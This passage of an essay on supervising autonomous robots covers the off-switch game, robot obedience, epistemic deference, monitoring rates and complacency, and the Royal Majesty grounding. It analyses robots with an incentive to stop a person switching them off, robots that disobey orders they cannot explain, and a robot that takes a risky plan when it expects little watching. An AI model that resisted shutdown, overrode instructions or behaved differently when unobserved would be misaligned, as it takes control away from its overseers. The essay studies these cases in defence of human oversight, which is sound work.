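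These people were familiar with controlling robots remotely, so lack of experience is unlikely to explain the results. But the expert program may have given low scores to people who used a good method that differed from its own. Taking over is also harder than stopping the robot, because a person who takes over has to do the task better than the robot, while the supervisor at the junction only has to prevent a bad delivery.

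In the second study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel it explored. The robot explored more after experienced or intermediate supervisors intervened than when left alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference, and in one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help.

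Novices intervened earliest, while those with more experience gave the robot time to solve the problem. Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. A supervisor's confidence that she should overrule a robot may therefore be a poor guide to whether she is right. The study included only five experts, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four results as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues built a failure into every tunnel, so the study did not measure how often people interrupt a robot that is doing well.

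Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Such requests would make it easier for a supervisor to know when to step in, but only if the robot detects that it has a problem. A robot following an old map without detecting the error would not ask.

### When a robot should defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of the same choice from the robot's side. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once and prevent her from stopping it, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. Only she knows U, the action's value to her, and switching off is worth 0.

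If the supervisor is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. In the planning study, a good detour is worth 50 points more than stopping and a bad one 250 points less. If the robot is 95% sure that its detour is good, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 250, or 35 points. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 points, because she stops the bad detours. The robot therefore gains 12.5 points by leaving her in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. The same result supports pausing to ask, as long as the delay does little harm.

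If the robot is certain that the detour is good, it has no incentive to wait. If it also thinks the person might wrongly stop it, it has an incentive not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

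For people who are imperfect but not hopeless, they assume that mistakes become less likely as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action's value increases. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on whether the action is good. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. In the detour example, the robot would stop gaining from her control if she misjudged more than about 21% of good detours and 21% of bad ones.

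A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Zahedi and Sreedharan cite the off-switch game as a parallel to their suggestion that designers could give a robot some doubt about its own model. But a robot can have too much doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences can't choose a sensible action to propose.

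In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of her orders. If she is not perfectly rational, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can recognise an order that doesn't fit her preferences. It gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying her.

That result assumes that the robot can represent everything the supervisor cares about. Suppose a delivery robot takes account of time and battery use but cannot represent noise, and the supervisor orders it to avoid the ward corridor at night. The robot can find no reason for the order, so it treats it as a mistake, uses the corridor anyway and wakes the patients. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots that lacked a relevant consideration obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots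 that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they should have but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to test whether a robot's model of human preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys its first several orders, perhaps ten, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make each order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot that used this test did better when its model was incomplete and no worse when it was complete. The test depends on a particular way of estimating preferences, and Milli and colleagues could not say whether a similarly simple test exists for other methods.

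### What carries over to the supervisor

A supervisor's model can have gaps too. If she doesn't know that the hospital closes the east corridor for cleaning at three o'clock, the robot's afternoon detours will look like errors to her. Milli and colleagues' test suggests that if the robot repeatedly does things she can't explain, and someone confirms that those actions were right, she should suspect her own model and overrule the robot less until she has corrected it.

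The off-switch game also shows how too much trust can make supervision useless. The robot gains by waiting for the supervisor because her decision is evidence about the detour. If she approves every detour because she assumes the robot has its reasons, it learns nothing from her approval. A cautious robot might propose a doubtful detour and rely on her to reject it if it is bad. If she allows it because the robot proposed it, neither of them has checked the corridor.

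In the game, the robot defers to the person because its aim is to give her what she wants, and she is the authority on that. The supervisor at the junction already knows that she wants the medicines on the ward. She defers to the robot because it may have better information about the corridors. That reason doesn't apply if the robot is pursuing a different goal.

Even a supervisor with a poor model of the robot has to consider how often it is wrong and how much harm a failure would do. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models of people are poor, but people have no matching reason to err on the side of deferring to robots.

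### When nobody can say what the right answer is

The acceptance threshold requires a list of possible results and a value for each. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions have no such list. They borrow a distinction between small worlds, where the options and outcomes are known, and large worlds, where some of them are unknown or people are still working out what they want. They say trust calibration makes sense only in small worlds.

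Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was justified because the system's answer was correct, but path length was only part of the problem. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration research reduces such decisions to whether to trust the machine, and that it requires a correct answer, which large worlds often lack. Advice can also change what people want, and with it the standard for judging the advice.

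Some decision theorists reply that trust calibration needs a better mathematical basis, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. Benk and Sokol answer that this basis works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. They also describe a stronger reply by Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), who argue that experiments often fail to specify the decision problem, and that studies that don't clearly state what participants stood to gain or lose should count as mainly descriptive. On this view, researchers cannot call a participant's choice a mistake if they have not said what a good choice would be. Benk and Sokol think this standard excludes the decisions that matter most.

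Hullman and colleagues make a good point about experiments such as the staged fire, where it was unclear which exit was better. But their point does not help a supervisor who has to act even when the problem is badly defined.

Benk and Sokol's objection seems stronger against the usual experiments than against the threshold itself. Many experiments let people only accept or reject the machine's answer, but decision theory doesn't require that limit, and adding the option to pause changed the best choice in the hospital example. The supervisor also doesn't need exact payoffs. If the chance that the robot is right is 0.61, stopping it is better whenever allowing a bad detour would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as stopping a good one. She can often judge that without agreeing with anyone on precise values.

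The supervisor can't set a threshold for a harm she hasn't thought of. Suppose the robot's detour through the west corridor takes it past the room of a patient with an infectious disease, and it carries the infection to the next ward. By her calculation, the detour would still be a success because the medicines arrived on time.

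## Whether to weigh or replace one's own judgement

To use the acceptance threshold, a supervisor needs to estimate the chance that the robot is right, and she often has her own opinion to take into account. Suppose she thinks the east corridor is clear, but the robot's turn west implies that it is blocked. She could treat the turn as strong evidence and weigh it against her own opinion, or she could set her opinion aside and defer to the robot. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for people who consult doctors and scientists.

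### The argument for replacing it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the replacement view to explain political authority. According to his normal justification thesis, people should normally accept an authority's directives if they would act on their existing reasons better by doing so than by deciding for themselves. The directives then replace those reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. Jäger's survey of the debate, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), quotes her principle that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a fine would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts against the law.

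Raz's main argument is about success rates. Suppose the robot makes 100 detours, and the east corridor is really blocked on 90 of them. Each time, the supervisor forms her own opinion, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the corridor is blocked. She will disagree with the robot about 34 times, and the robot will be right in 27 of those cases.

| How she settles disagreements | Times she is right, out of 100 |
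|---|---|
| Always sides with the robot | 90 |
| Sides with herself one time in five, at random | 86 |
| Sides with herself half the time, at random | 80 |
| Always sides with herself | 70 |

Giving the robot's verdict extra weight helps a supervisor, but she relies on her own poorer judgement whenever she overrules it. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's record only by letting its verdict replace hers. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about three-quarters of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time.

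### The argument for weighing it

Lackey (2018) replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that even if people should always follow an authority, they need not disregard their own reasons. The supervisor could give the robot's verdict so much weight that it always prevailed, and she would still be right 90 times.

Lackey also denies that the supervisor should always follow the robot. In the table, she overrules it at random. Suppose instead that she overrules it only when she has walked past the corridor herself that afternoon, and that she has done this in five of the seven disagreements in which she is right and one of the 27 in which the robot is right. She would then be right 94 times. An exception like this improves her record if she is right in more than half of the cases it covers. But people may not be able to pick out such cases, and most of the judges in the bail study could not.

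Weighing her own judgement also affects how confident she should be, even when it doesn't change which side she takes. When she and the robot disagree, it is right 27 times in 34, or 79%. When they agree, it is right 63 times in 66, or 95%. On the replacement view, she would be 90% confident in both cases. With the planning study's payoffs, she needs to be 83% confident in the robot to let a detour continue, so she would let every detour continue and earn 70 points on average. If she weighed her own opinion, she would stop the robot whenever they disagreed and earn 74.

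These figures are correct only if her mistakes are independent of the robot's. If both are working from the same wrong floor plan, their agreement is much less reassuring. Forty robots sharing one map would not add much evidence either. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, explains that agreement among experts is stronger evidence the more independently they reached their conclusions.

### Clear mistakes

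Lackey's most serious objection is that once an authority's verdict has replaced all of a person's own reasons, the person seems to have nothing left that could show the verdict is absurd. Zagzebski answers with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts his belief that the dose is too high more than his judgement that the doctor is a good guide, so he can stop treating her as an authority. As long as he regards her as one, her advice still replaces his own reasons.

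Zagzebski's answer doesn't work as it stands. The patient has to compare the doctor's advice with his own beliefs about pills to decide that the dose is absurd, and Lackey points out that this is weighing. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends the replacement view but agrees that her answer fails. He compares a replaced reason to the red appearance of an object after someone has reported that a red lamp is shining on it. The appearance no longer shows what colour the object is, and it can't show that the report was false, however red the object looks.

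Grundmann answers that an expert's verdict replaces only the reasons within the expert's field. The patient can still notice that other doctors don't prescribe 4,000 pills, or that the advice contradicts itself or conflicts with another science. Grundmann accepts that in an isolated community with one doctor, it could be rational to believe her. He also argues that absurdity is a poor sign of error, since correct expert claims often seem absurd to non-experts. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, but about 85% of people don't switch.

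For the hospital supervisor, this answer deals with some gross errors but not others. If the robot reports that it has travelled 300 metres in two seconds, she can reject the report using basic physics. But if it heads for the steps at the far end of the west corridor, she is alarmed because she knows the building's layout, which belongs to the robot's own field. Grundmann would let her use that knowledge if she had reason to think the robot lacked it. The best sign that the steps are missing from its map is that a robot on wheels is driving towards them, and she can recognise that sign only because she knows the steps are there. A rule that set this knowledge aside until she had other evidence would fail when she most needed it.

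### More information or better reasoning

An expert may have more information than other people or may reason better from the same information. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls these a database expert and an analyst expert, and they call for different kinds of deference. Let A be the claim that the detour will work, and E everything the supervisor knows. If the robot is a database expert, she should adopt its probability for A as it stands:

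P(A | the robot's probability for A is x) = x.

If it is an analyst expert, she should adopt the probability it would give to A if it knew what she knows:

P(A | E, and the robot's probability for A given E is x) = x.

Suppose a cleaner tells the supervisor about a spill in the west corridor that the robot's sensors can't detect. The robot estimates that it has a 95% chance of reaching the ward, but its route planner would put the chance at 60% given a wet floor. Even if the planner is much better than she is at such estimates, she should use 60%, because the 95% figure doesn't account for the spill. If she can't tell the robot about the spill, she will have to lower the figure herself.

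The supervisor's belief that the east corridor is clear may deserve no weight if it comes only from a floor plan that the robot also has, and the robot has a sensor reading as well. Counting her belief separately would then use the same evidence twice.

Grundmann would agree that the spill should count. His argument for replacement applies only if the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks. He thinks laypeople rarely have such evidence, which is plausible when a pupil is learning physics from Einstein's work but much less plausible when a supervisor is overseeing a delivery robot. The robot has only the information from its map, sensors and messages, and a supervisor who talks to cleaners and porters will often have information that it lacks. In those cases, the two views have much the same implications for her, and they differ mainly over how she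 should treat evidence that she and the robot share.

However, she may not know which evidence they share. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him, although it is unclear whether the instructor had considered his reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks this problem is worse with AI, because users may assume that a system with an excellent record and hidden reasoning has already considered their reasons.

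Lange therefore prefers weighing, and proposes that people follow a system of proven reliability unless

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated it
- it shows systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

In practice, Lange's rule is fairly close to Grundmann's restricted version of replacement, although Lange presents it as an alternative to replacement. If none of the exceptions applies, the user's own reasons make no difference to the result.

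Worsnip describes a more practical argument for replacement. An ideal reasoner might give her own judgement a little weight, but real people tend to give theirs too much, so they may do better to give it none. This argument seems most convincing for people who can't assess the evidence at all. A supervisor who has never learned to read the robot's raw sensor data should probably not try to correct the robot's interpretation of it. The tunnel study gives good reason to take the argument seriously, because its novices were as confident as the experts even though their interventions brought no clear benefit. The argument seems less convincing when a supervisor can take account of the evidence without special skill, as with a spill.

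### Whether a machine can be an authority

Raz and Zagzebski were writing about people. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald considered whether machines could have the same role, and Lange cites him to support the view that some could. On this view, an authority must be reliable and much better placed than the user to know the answer, but it doesn't need beliefs. Lange adds that few current systems would meet his own requirements, which include sustained accuracy and a way for users to tell when an exception applies.

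Critics think reliability isn't enough to make a machine an expert or an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that accurate predictions don't give a machine genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that people would be obliged to rely on them. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) responds to Hauswald by arguing that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a different critic, Boisseau, by arguing that a machine could be a source of authority without being an expert.

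A machine's inability to take responsibility seems a weak reason not to believe it. A smoke detector can't take responsibility either, but people are usually right to believe it. Responsibility matters more when somebody has to justify the decision. Jäger describes theories of testimony on which a speaker who tells someone something also assures them that it is true, so the listener can refer any challenge back to the speaker. If a porter wrongly tells the supervisor that the east corridor is blocked, she can send anyone who complains to him, but she can't send them to a robot that made the same mistake.

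### Facts, goals and the stop button

Having better information about the corridors doesn't make a robot better at deciding what the hospital's priorities should be. Worsnip similarly argues that an epidemiologist is an expert on how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, warns that what people present as expert opinion often contains values from outside the expert's field.

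A choice of route can reflect such values too. Suppose the robot takes a route that is three minutes slower to save battery. The supervisor can accept its estimates of time and battery use but still decide that delivering the medicines sooner matters more than saving battery. If the choice of route determines which of two patients waits for a painkiller, the decision is partly a moral one, which gives her a further reason not to leave it to the robot. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter, 2014) describes the intuition that people who accept a moral verdict just because someone says so have not properly met their responsibilities as moral agents.

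A supervisor can also believe the robot without giving up the power to stop it. Grundmann mentions the possibility that evidence is strong enough to justify believing a doctor but too weak to justify taking the pills. Similarly, a supervisor can believe the robot is probably right and still have good reason to stop it.

Even if the supervisor is confident enough to let the robot continue, she has good reason to keep a working stop button. A camera might show water across the corridor a minute later, and that information would be of little use if she could no longer stop the robot. Lange makes a similar case for human control without appealing to any moral or political value, arguing that somebody has to be able to notice when one of the exceptions applies and act on it. The argument is weaker if the supervisor tends to stop good detours, but the hospital could then keep the button connected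 and limit the reasons for which she may use it.

### Answering for the result

The supervisor is responsible for the delivery whether she weighs her own judgement against the robot's or replaces it with the robot's. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand intellectual work to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers. If the same is true in a hospital, she can't excuse a failed delivery by saying the robot chose the route.

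This may give the supervisor a reason to understand the robot's decisions as well as to be right about them. Lackey argues that experts need more than knowledge before they can properly assert something. She imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it, so Lackey thinks the oncologist should not state it outright. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that the division of labour in science makes such second-hand assertions frequent and inevitable. Hospitals depend on a similar division of labour, and they would hardly function if staff could act on a colleague's report only when they understood the reasons for it.

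But the supervisor may have to justify her reliance to other people. *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (Ward, 2016) argues that only a weak form of deference is appropriate in English courts, or anywhere else that people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. An inquiry into a failed delivery might ask the supervisor why she let the robot continue. She could answer without knowing exactly why it turned west, for example by saying that eight of its last ten detours had succeeded, that a technician had tested its sensors that morning, and that nobody had reported a problem in the west corridor. Saying only that the robot usually knows best would not be an adequate answer.

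Her responsibility therefore gives her a strong reason to understand when the robot is reliable and what it can't detect. This would also improve her decisions, since a supervisor who knows that the sensors miss liquids will see why the cleaner's message matters. But her responsibility gives her a much weaker reason to insist on understanding each detour before she allows it, because a patient who needs the drug within ten minutes would suffer from the delay.

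A supervisor can often try to understand a robot's decision later. Grundmann suggests that laypeople first accept an expert's verdict and then try to work out the reasoning behind it. If they regularly reach the same conclusions as the expert, they can begin to rely on their own understanding. A supervisor could do this with the day's detours at the end of her shift. Lackey points out that people who have relied entirely on an authority have very little evidence of their own if they later lose confidence in it, and reviewing the detours would help with that problem too.

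## When watching less becomes complacency

A supervisor can weigh the robot's judgement against her own only if she is watching when it turns west. Suppose she was ordering supplies when it turned, and it went down the steps. This one missed failure is weak evidence that she was complacent, though the hospital might well call her that in its incident report. Complacency depends on how she divides her attention over many deliveries.

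### Why a missed failure isn't enough

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling operators complacent for missing a signal. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A supervisor with ten robots can't watch them all at once, so however well she divides her time, a robot will sometimes fail while she is looking at another. But a supervisor who never looks at the screen will miss no failures in a week when none occur.

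On this view, a supervisor is complacent only if she looks at the robots less often than is optimal, given how they behave and what else she has to do. Parasuraman and Manzey took a similar position in their 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias. They describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the tasks people do by hand, and note that this shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

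People can also miss a signal while watching. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, explains that whether people notice a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence they want before acting. A supervisor could look straight at the floor plan and miss the turn west because the two corridors are a few millimetres apart on her screen.

SKYbrary also reports a more awkward objection, that the optimal rate of looking is very difficult to define rigorously. If nobody can define it, nobody can show that a supervisor looked too rarely. Simple arithmetic suggests that this difficulty is real but often matters less than it seems.

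### How to compute the standard

Let p be the chance that the robot succeeds, c what the supervisor gives up by watching, L the loss she prevents by catching a failure, and d the chance that she catches it. If she never stops a good plan by mistake, watching pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

In Zahedi and Sreedharan's planning study, watching meant giving up the 100 points for labelling pictures, and catching a failure was worth 250. If watching catches every failure, it pays only when the chance of failure is above 100/250, which means that the robot's chance of success is below 0.6. (That follows the instructions to participants. The main text of Zahedi and Sreedharan could also mean that participants lost their labelling points when an unwatched robot failed, which would raise the figure to about 0.71.)

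The acceptance threshold with the same payoffs was 5/6, so for some success rates a supervisor should not watch the robot but should stop it if she is already watching. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time. She earns 140 points on average by labelling pictures and only 90 by watching, even if she catches every failure. But if she is already watching, she has given up the labelling points, and she should stop a plan with an 80% chance of success because stopping earns 50 points and continuing earns 40 on average.

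By this standard, many participants watched too much. Those at the highest trust level still watched in nearly a quarter of rounds, even though their trust scores, treated as probabilities, were well above 0.6.

The result depends heavily on the cost of attention and the harm at stake, as two invented hospital cases show.

| Case | Cost of watching | Loss prevented by catching a failure | Watching pays if the chance of success is below |
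|---|---|---|---|
| Planning study | 100 | 250 | 0.60 |
| The robot may fall down the steps | 100 | 2,050 | 0.95 |
| A brief glance is enough | 5 | 250 | 0.98 |

Oddly, the formula also implies that people who are worse at spotting failures should watch less. For a participant in the planning study who caught only half of them, watching would be worthwhile only when the robot's chance of success was below 0.2. A hospital whose supervisors often miss failures would do better to redesign the screen than to tell them to concentrate.

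A supervisor can also look at the floor plan from time to time instead of following a whole delivery. Suppose each look costs c, failures happen at an average rate of λ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs h. If she looks every T minutes, she discovers a failure T/2 minutes late on average, so the cost per minute is roughly

c/T + λhT/2.

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If she loses 1 point for each look and 5 points for each minute of delay, and the robot gets stuck once in 1,000 minutes, she should look every 20 minutes. She will then find a stuck robot 10 minutes late on average, and sometimes nearly 20 minutes late, without being complacent.

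If the robot becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes. A log would show her checking half as often, which would be the right response. She would be complacent if she let the interval grow to three hours, which would more than double the total cost. But an interval of 60 minutes would raise it by only about 8%. In a case like this, the hospital can recognise a supervisor who checks far too rarely without knowing the exact optimal rate.

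The calculation assumes that harm builds up gradually. It works for medicines waiting in a corridor, but not for a robot approaching a flight of steps, where checking a minute late is useless.

### Dividing an hour between a robot and exam papers

In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati tested how well people find this kind of optimum. They imagined a robot that has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. Its safe plan is to deliver the coffee first, then go back down a long corridor for the parcel. Its risky plan is to carry both on one tray, which saves a trip but may spill coffee on the parcel.

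In their example, the safe plan costs the robot 17.80 units. The risky plan costs it 13.54 if nobody is watching and 26.54 if a supervisor who objects sees it and stops it partway. Let q be the proportion of the time she watches. The robot will prefer the safe plan if

26.54q + 13.54(1 − q) > 17.80,

which means that q has to be above 4.26/13, or about a third. The optimum in the study was 32.7% of an hour, or 19.62 minutes. Beyond that point, extra watching takes up her time without improving the robot's behaviour.

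Watching works as a deterrent here because the robot chooses its plan based on a rough estimate of how much of the hour the supervisor will watch. A delivery robot with an outdated map would make the same mistakes whether or not anyone was watching, so there is no reason to watch it for a third of the time in particular.

Sengupta and his co-authors recruited 32 graduate engineering students. Each student imagined being responsible for the robot for an hour and divided the hour between monitoring it and marking exam papers for pay. The students saw the payoffs and learned that the robot might take the risky plan if they watched too little. They did this five times and received their results after each trial.

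In the first trial, 18 students watched more than they needed to, 9 watched too little and 5 came close to the optimum. The 9 who watched too little hoped to earn more from marking but earned less because the robot took the risky plan and failed. By the last two trials, most students had moved towards the optimum, and very few watched for less than 25% or more than 70% of the hour.

Watching too little was a more serious mistake than watching too much. A student who watched for 25 minutes lost about 5 minutes of marking, while one who watched for 19 got the risky plan. Watching a bit too long was therefore a sensible precaution for anyone who had not worked out the exact figure. The 18 may have made a better choice than their distance from the optimum suggests, although those who watched for the whole hour lost a lot of marking time.

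Fifteen students earned well on average but kept changing their strategy. They sometimes cut their watching too far and lost heavily when the robot took the risky plan. This fits the definition of complacency, but excessive trust probably didn't cause it, because the students knew what the robot might do. They seem to have been testing how little watching was enough.

The hour and the pay were imaginary, and most students finished all five trials within five minutes. A student could allot 20 minutes to the robot without having to sit through them, so the study measured how people plan their attention but not whether they can keep to the plan.

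In the paper's calculations, what a supervisor watches can also matter as much as how long she watches. In the full model, reading the robot's plan before it starts puts a burden of 0.95 on her, while watching it carry out the safe plan puts a burden of 8. The robot loses less if she stops it at the planning stage, so she has to check more often to deter it, about 43% of the time instead of 33%. But her average burden falls from about 2.6 to 0.4. This works only if the robot shows her its real plan and keeps to it, as the model assumes.

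### Steady reliability and missed failures

The best-known experiments on complacency required people to pay attention for longer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to notice the malfunctions the routine missed.

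The routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the constant reliability had made participants complacent.

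When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference, so the failures were visible enough to people who were looking for them. With the other tasks added, participants probably gave more of their attention to steering and fuel, and those with the changing routine may have stayed more aware that it could fail.

This is good evidence that automation with steady reliability can lead people to miss failures when they are busy, but weaker evidence of complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense. The study measured how many failures participants detected, and even a person who divides attention well between three tasks will miss some. It also compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't establish that people monitor a machine less well as it becomes more reliable.

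*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model intended to supply the missing standard. The model scores how efficiently participants in a flight simulation divide their attention, so that they can be compared with an optimal strategy. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them careless, they should have become less efficient.

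In that model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, while in the formula for a stuck robot, a more reliable machine needs fewer checks. The right standard for checking evidently depends on the details of the task, so a hospital could not use one developed for a flight simulator. The participants in the cat-feeding study, whose checks declined over three weeks, are easier to judge because a known schedule of checks would have guaranteed the cat's safety.

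### Skills that fade without use

The calculations so far treat the supervisor's ability to catch and correct failures as fixed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes it. Her examples come mainly from process plants, where an experienced operator can move the process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

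Knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, so manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act as soon as they look up from other work has very little current information to base a decision on.

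Catching a failure helps only if the supervisor can do something about it. If lost skill halves the share of failures she can correct, it also halves the benefit of watching. A supervisor who looks away from a reliable machine may be making the right choice each day and still, over several years, be losing the skill she needs when it fails. A calculation that covers only today's deliveries leaves out that loss.

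Practice may be a better remedy than more watching, which does little to maintain skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would otherwise get so little practice. The hospital supervisor needs no great skill to press a stop button, but she does need to know which detours make sense. She could keep that knowledge current by walking the robot's routes now and then.

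Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch for rare failures at all. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The flight simulator results don't contradict this, since each session lasted only 30 minutes. If she is right, a hospital that expects a supervisor to watch a floor plan for four hours without a lapse has set a standard nobody can meet, and it can't fairly call the supervisor complacent for falling short.

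An automatic alarm could replace constant human monitoring, but somebody would still have to notice when the alarm stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can even compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. For the delivery robot, that might mean stopping with a loud alert when its sensors and its map disagree, instead of quietly choosing another corridor.

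### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

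The ship had left Bermuda at about midday the day before. In *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) explain that shortly after departure its GPS receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. As wind and current push the ship sideways, the error in this estimate can grow unnoticed. The autopilot kept using the estimated position.

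The officers trusted the GPS receiver too much, because they relied on the positions it reported after they were no longer based on satellites. The same level of trust may have been sensible while the receiver was working. Their trust lacked temporal specificity, meaning that it did not fall when the receiver's capability did.

They also divided their attention badly. Looking at the automated position more often would not have helped, because the position was wrong. They needed to compare it with an independent source, and the ship had a second navigation receiver that used Loran-C, a system of radio signals from land. The error built up over more than a day, at well under a mile an hour on average, so a comparison every few hours would have taken very little attention and should have revealed the error long before the ship reached the shoals.

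A depth alarm could have provided another independent check. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that nobody changed the alarm setting from 0 metres to 3 metres when the ship left Bermuda, so it could not go off. Set to 3 metres, it would have sounded as the ship passed over two other shoals.

The NTSB attributed the accident partly to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, but also to the cruise line's failure to train them adequately in that system and to deficiencies in its design. *On Your Watch*, an article on bridge automation, criticises the NTSB for calling the accident a "single-point catastrophic failure". It argues that several factors were necessary, and that the gap between the ship's actual position and where the crew thought it was grew unnoticed. This is a good reason to look beyond complacency, since better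 training or a more obvious warning might have prevented the accident with the same officers on watch.

### Misjudging a risk and accepting one

Excessive trust and poorly allocated attention need different remedies. A supervisor who thinks the robot never fails needs better information about its record, while one who knows how often it fails but has forty robots to watch needs fewer robots or better alarms. Gemma Innes-Jones made a similar distinction in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses. She proposed asking whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they were willing to tolerate it, instead of labelling them complacent.

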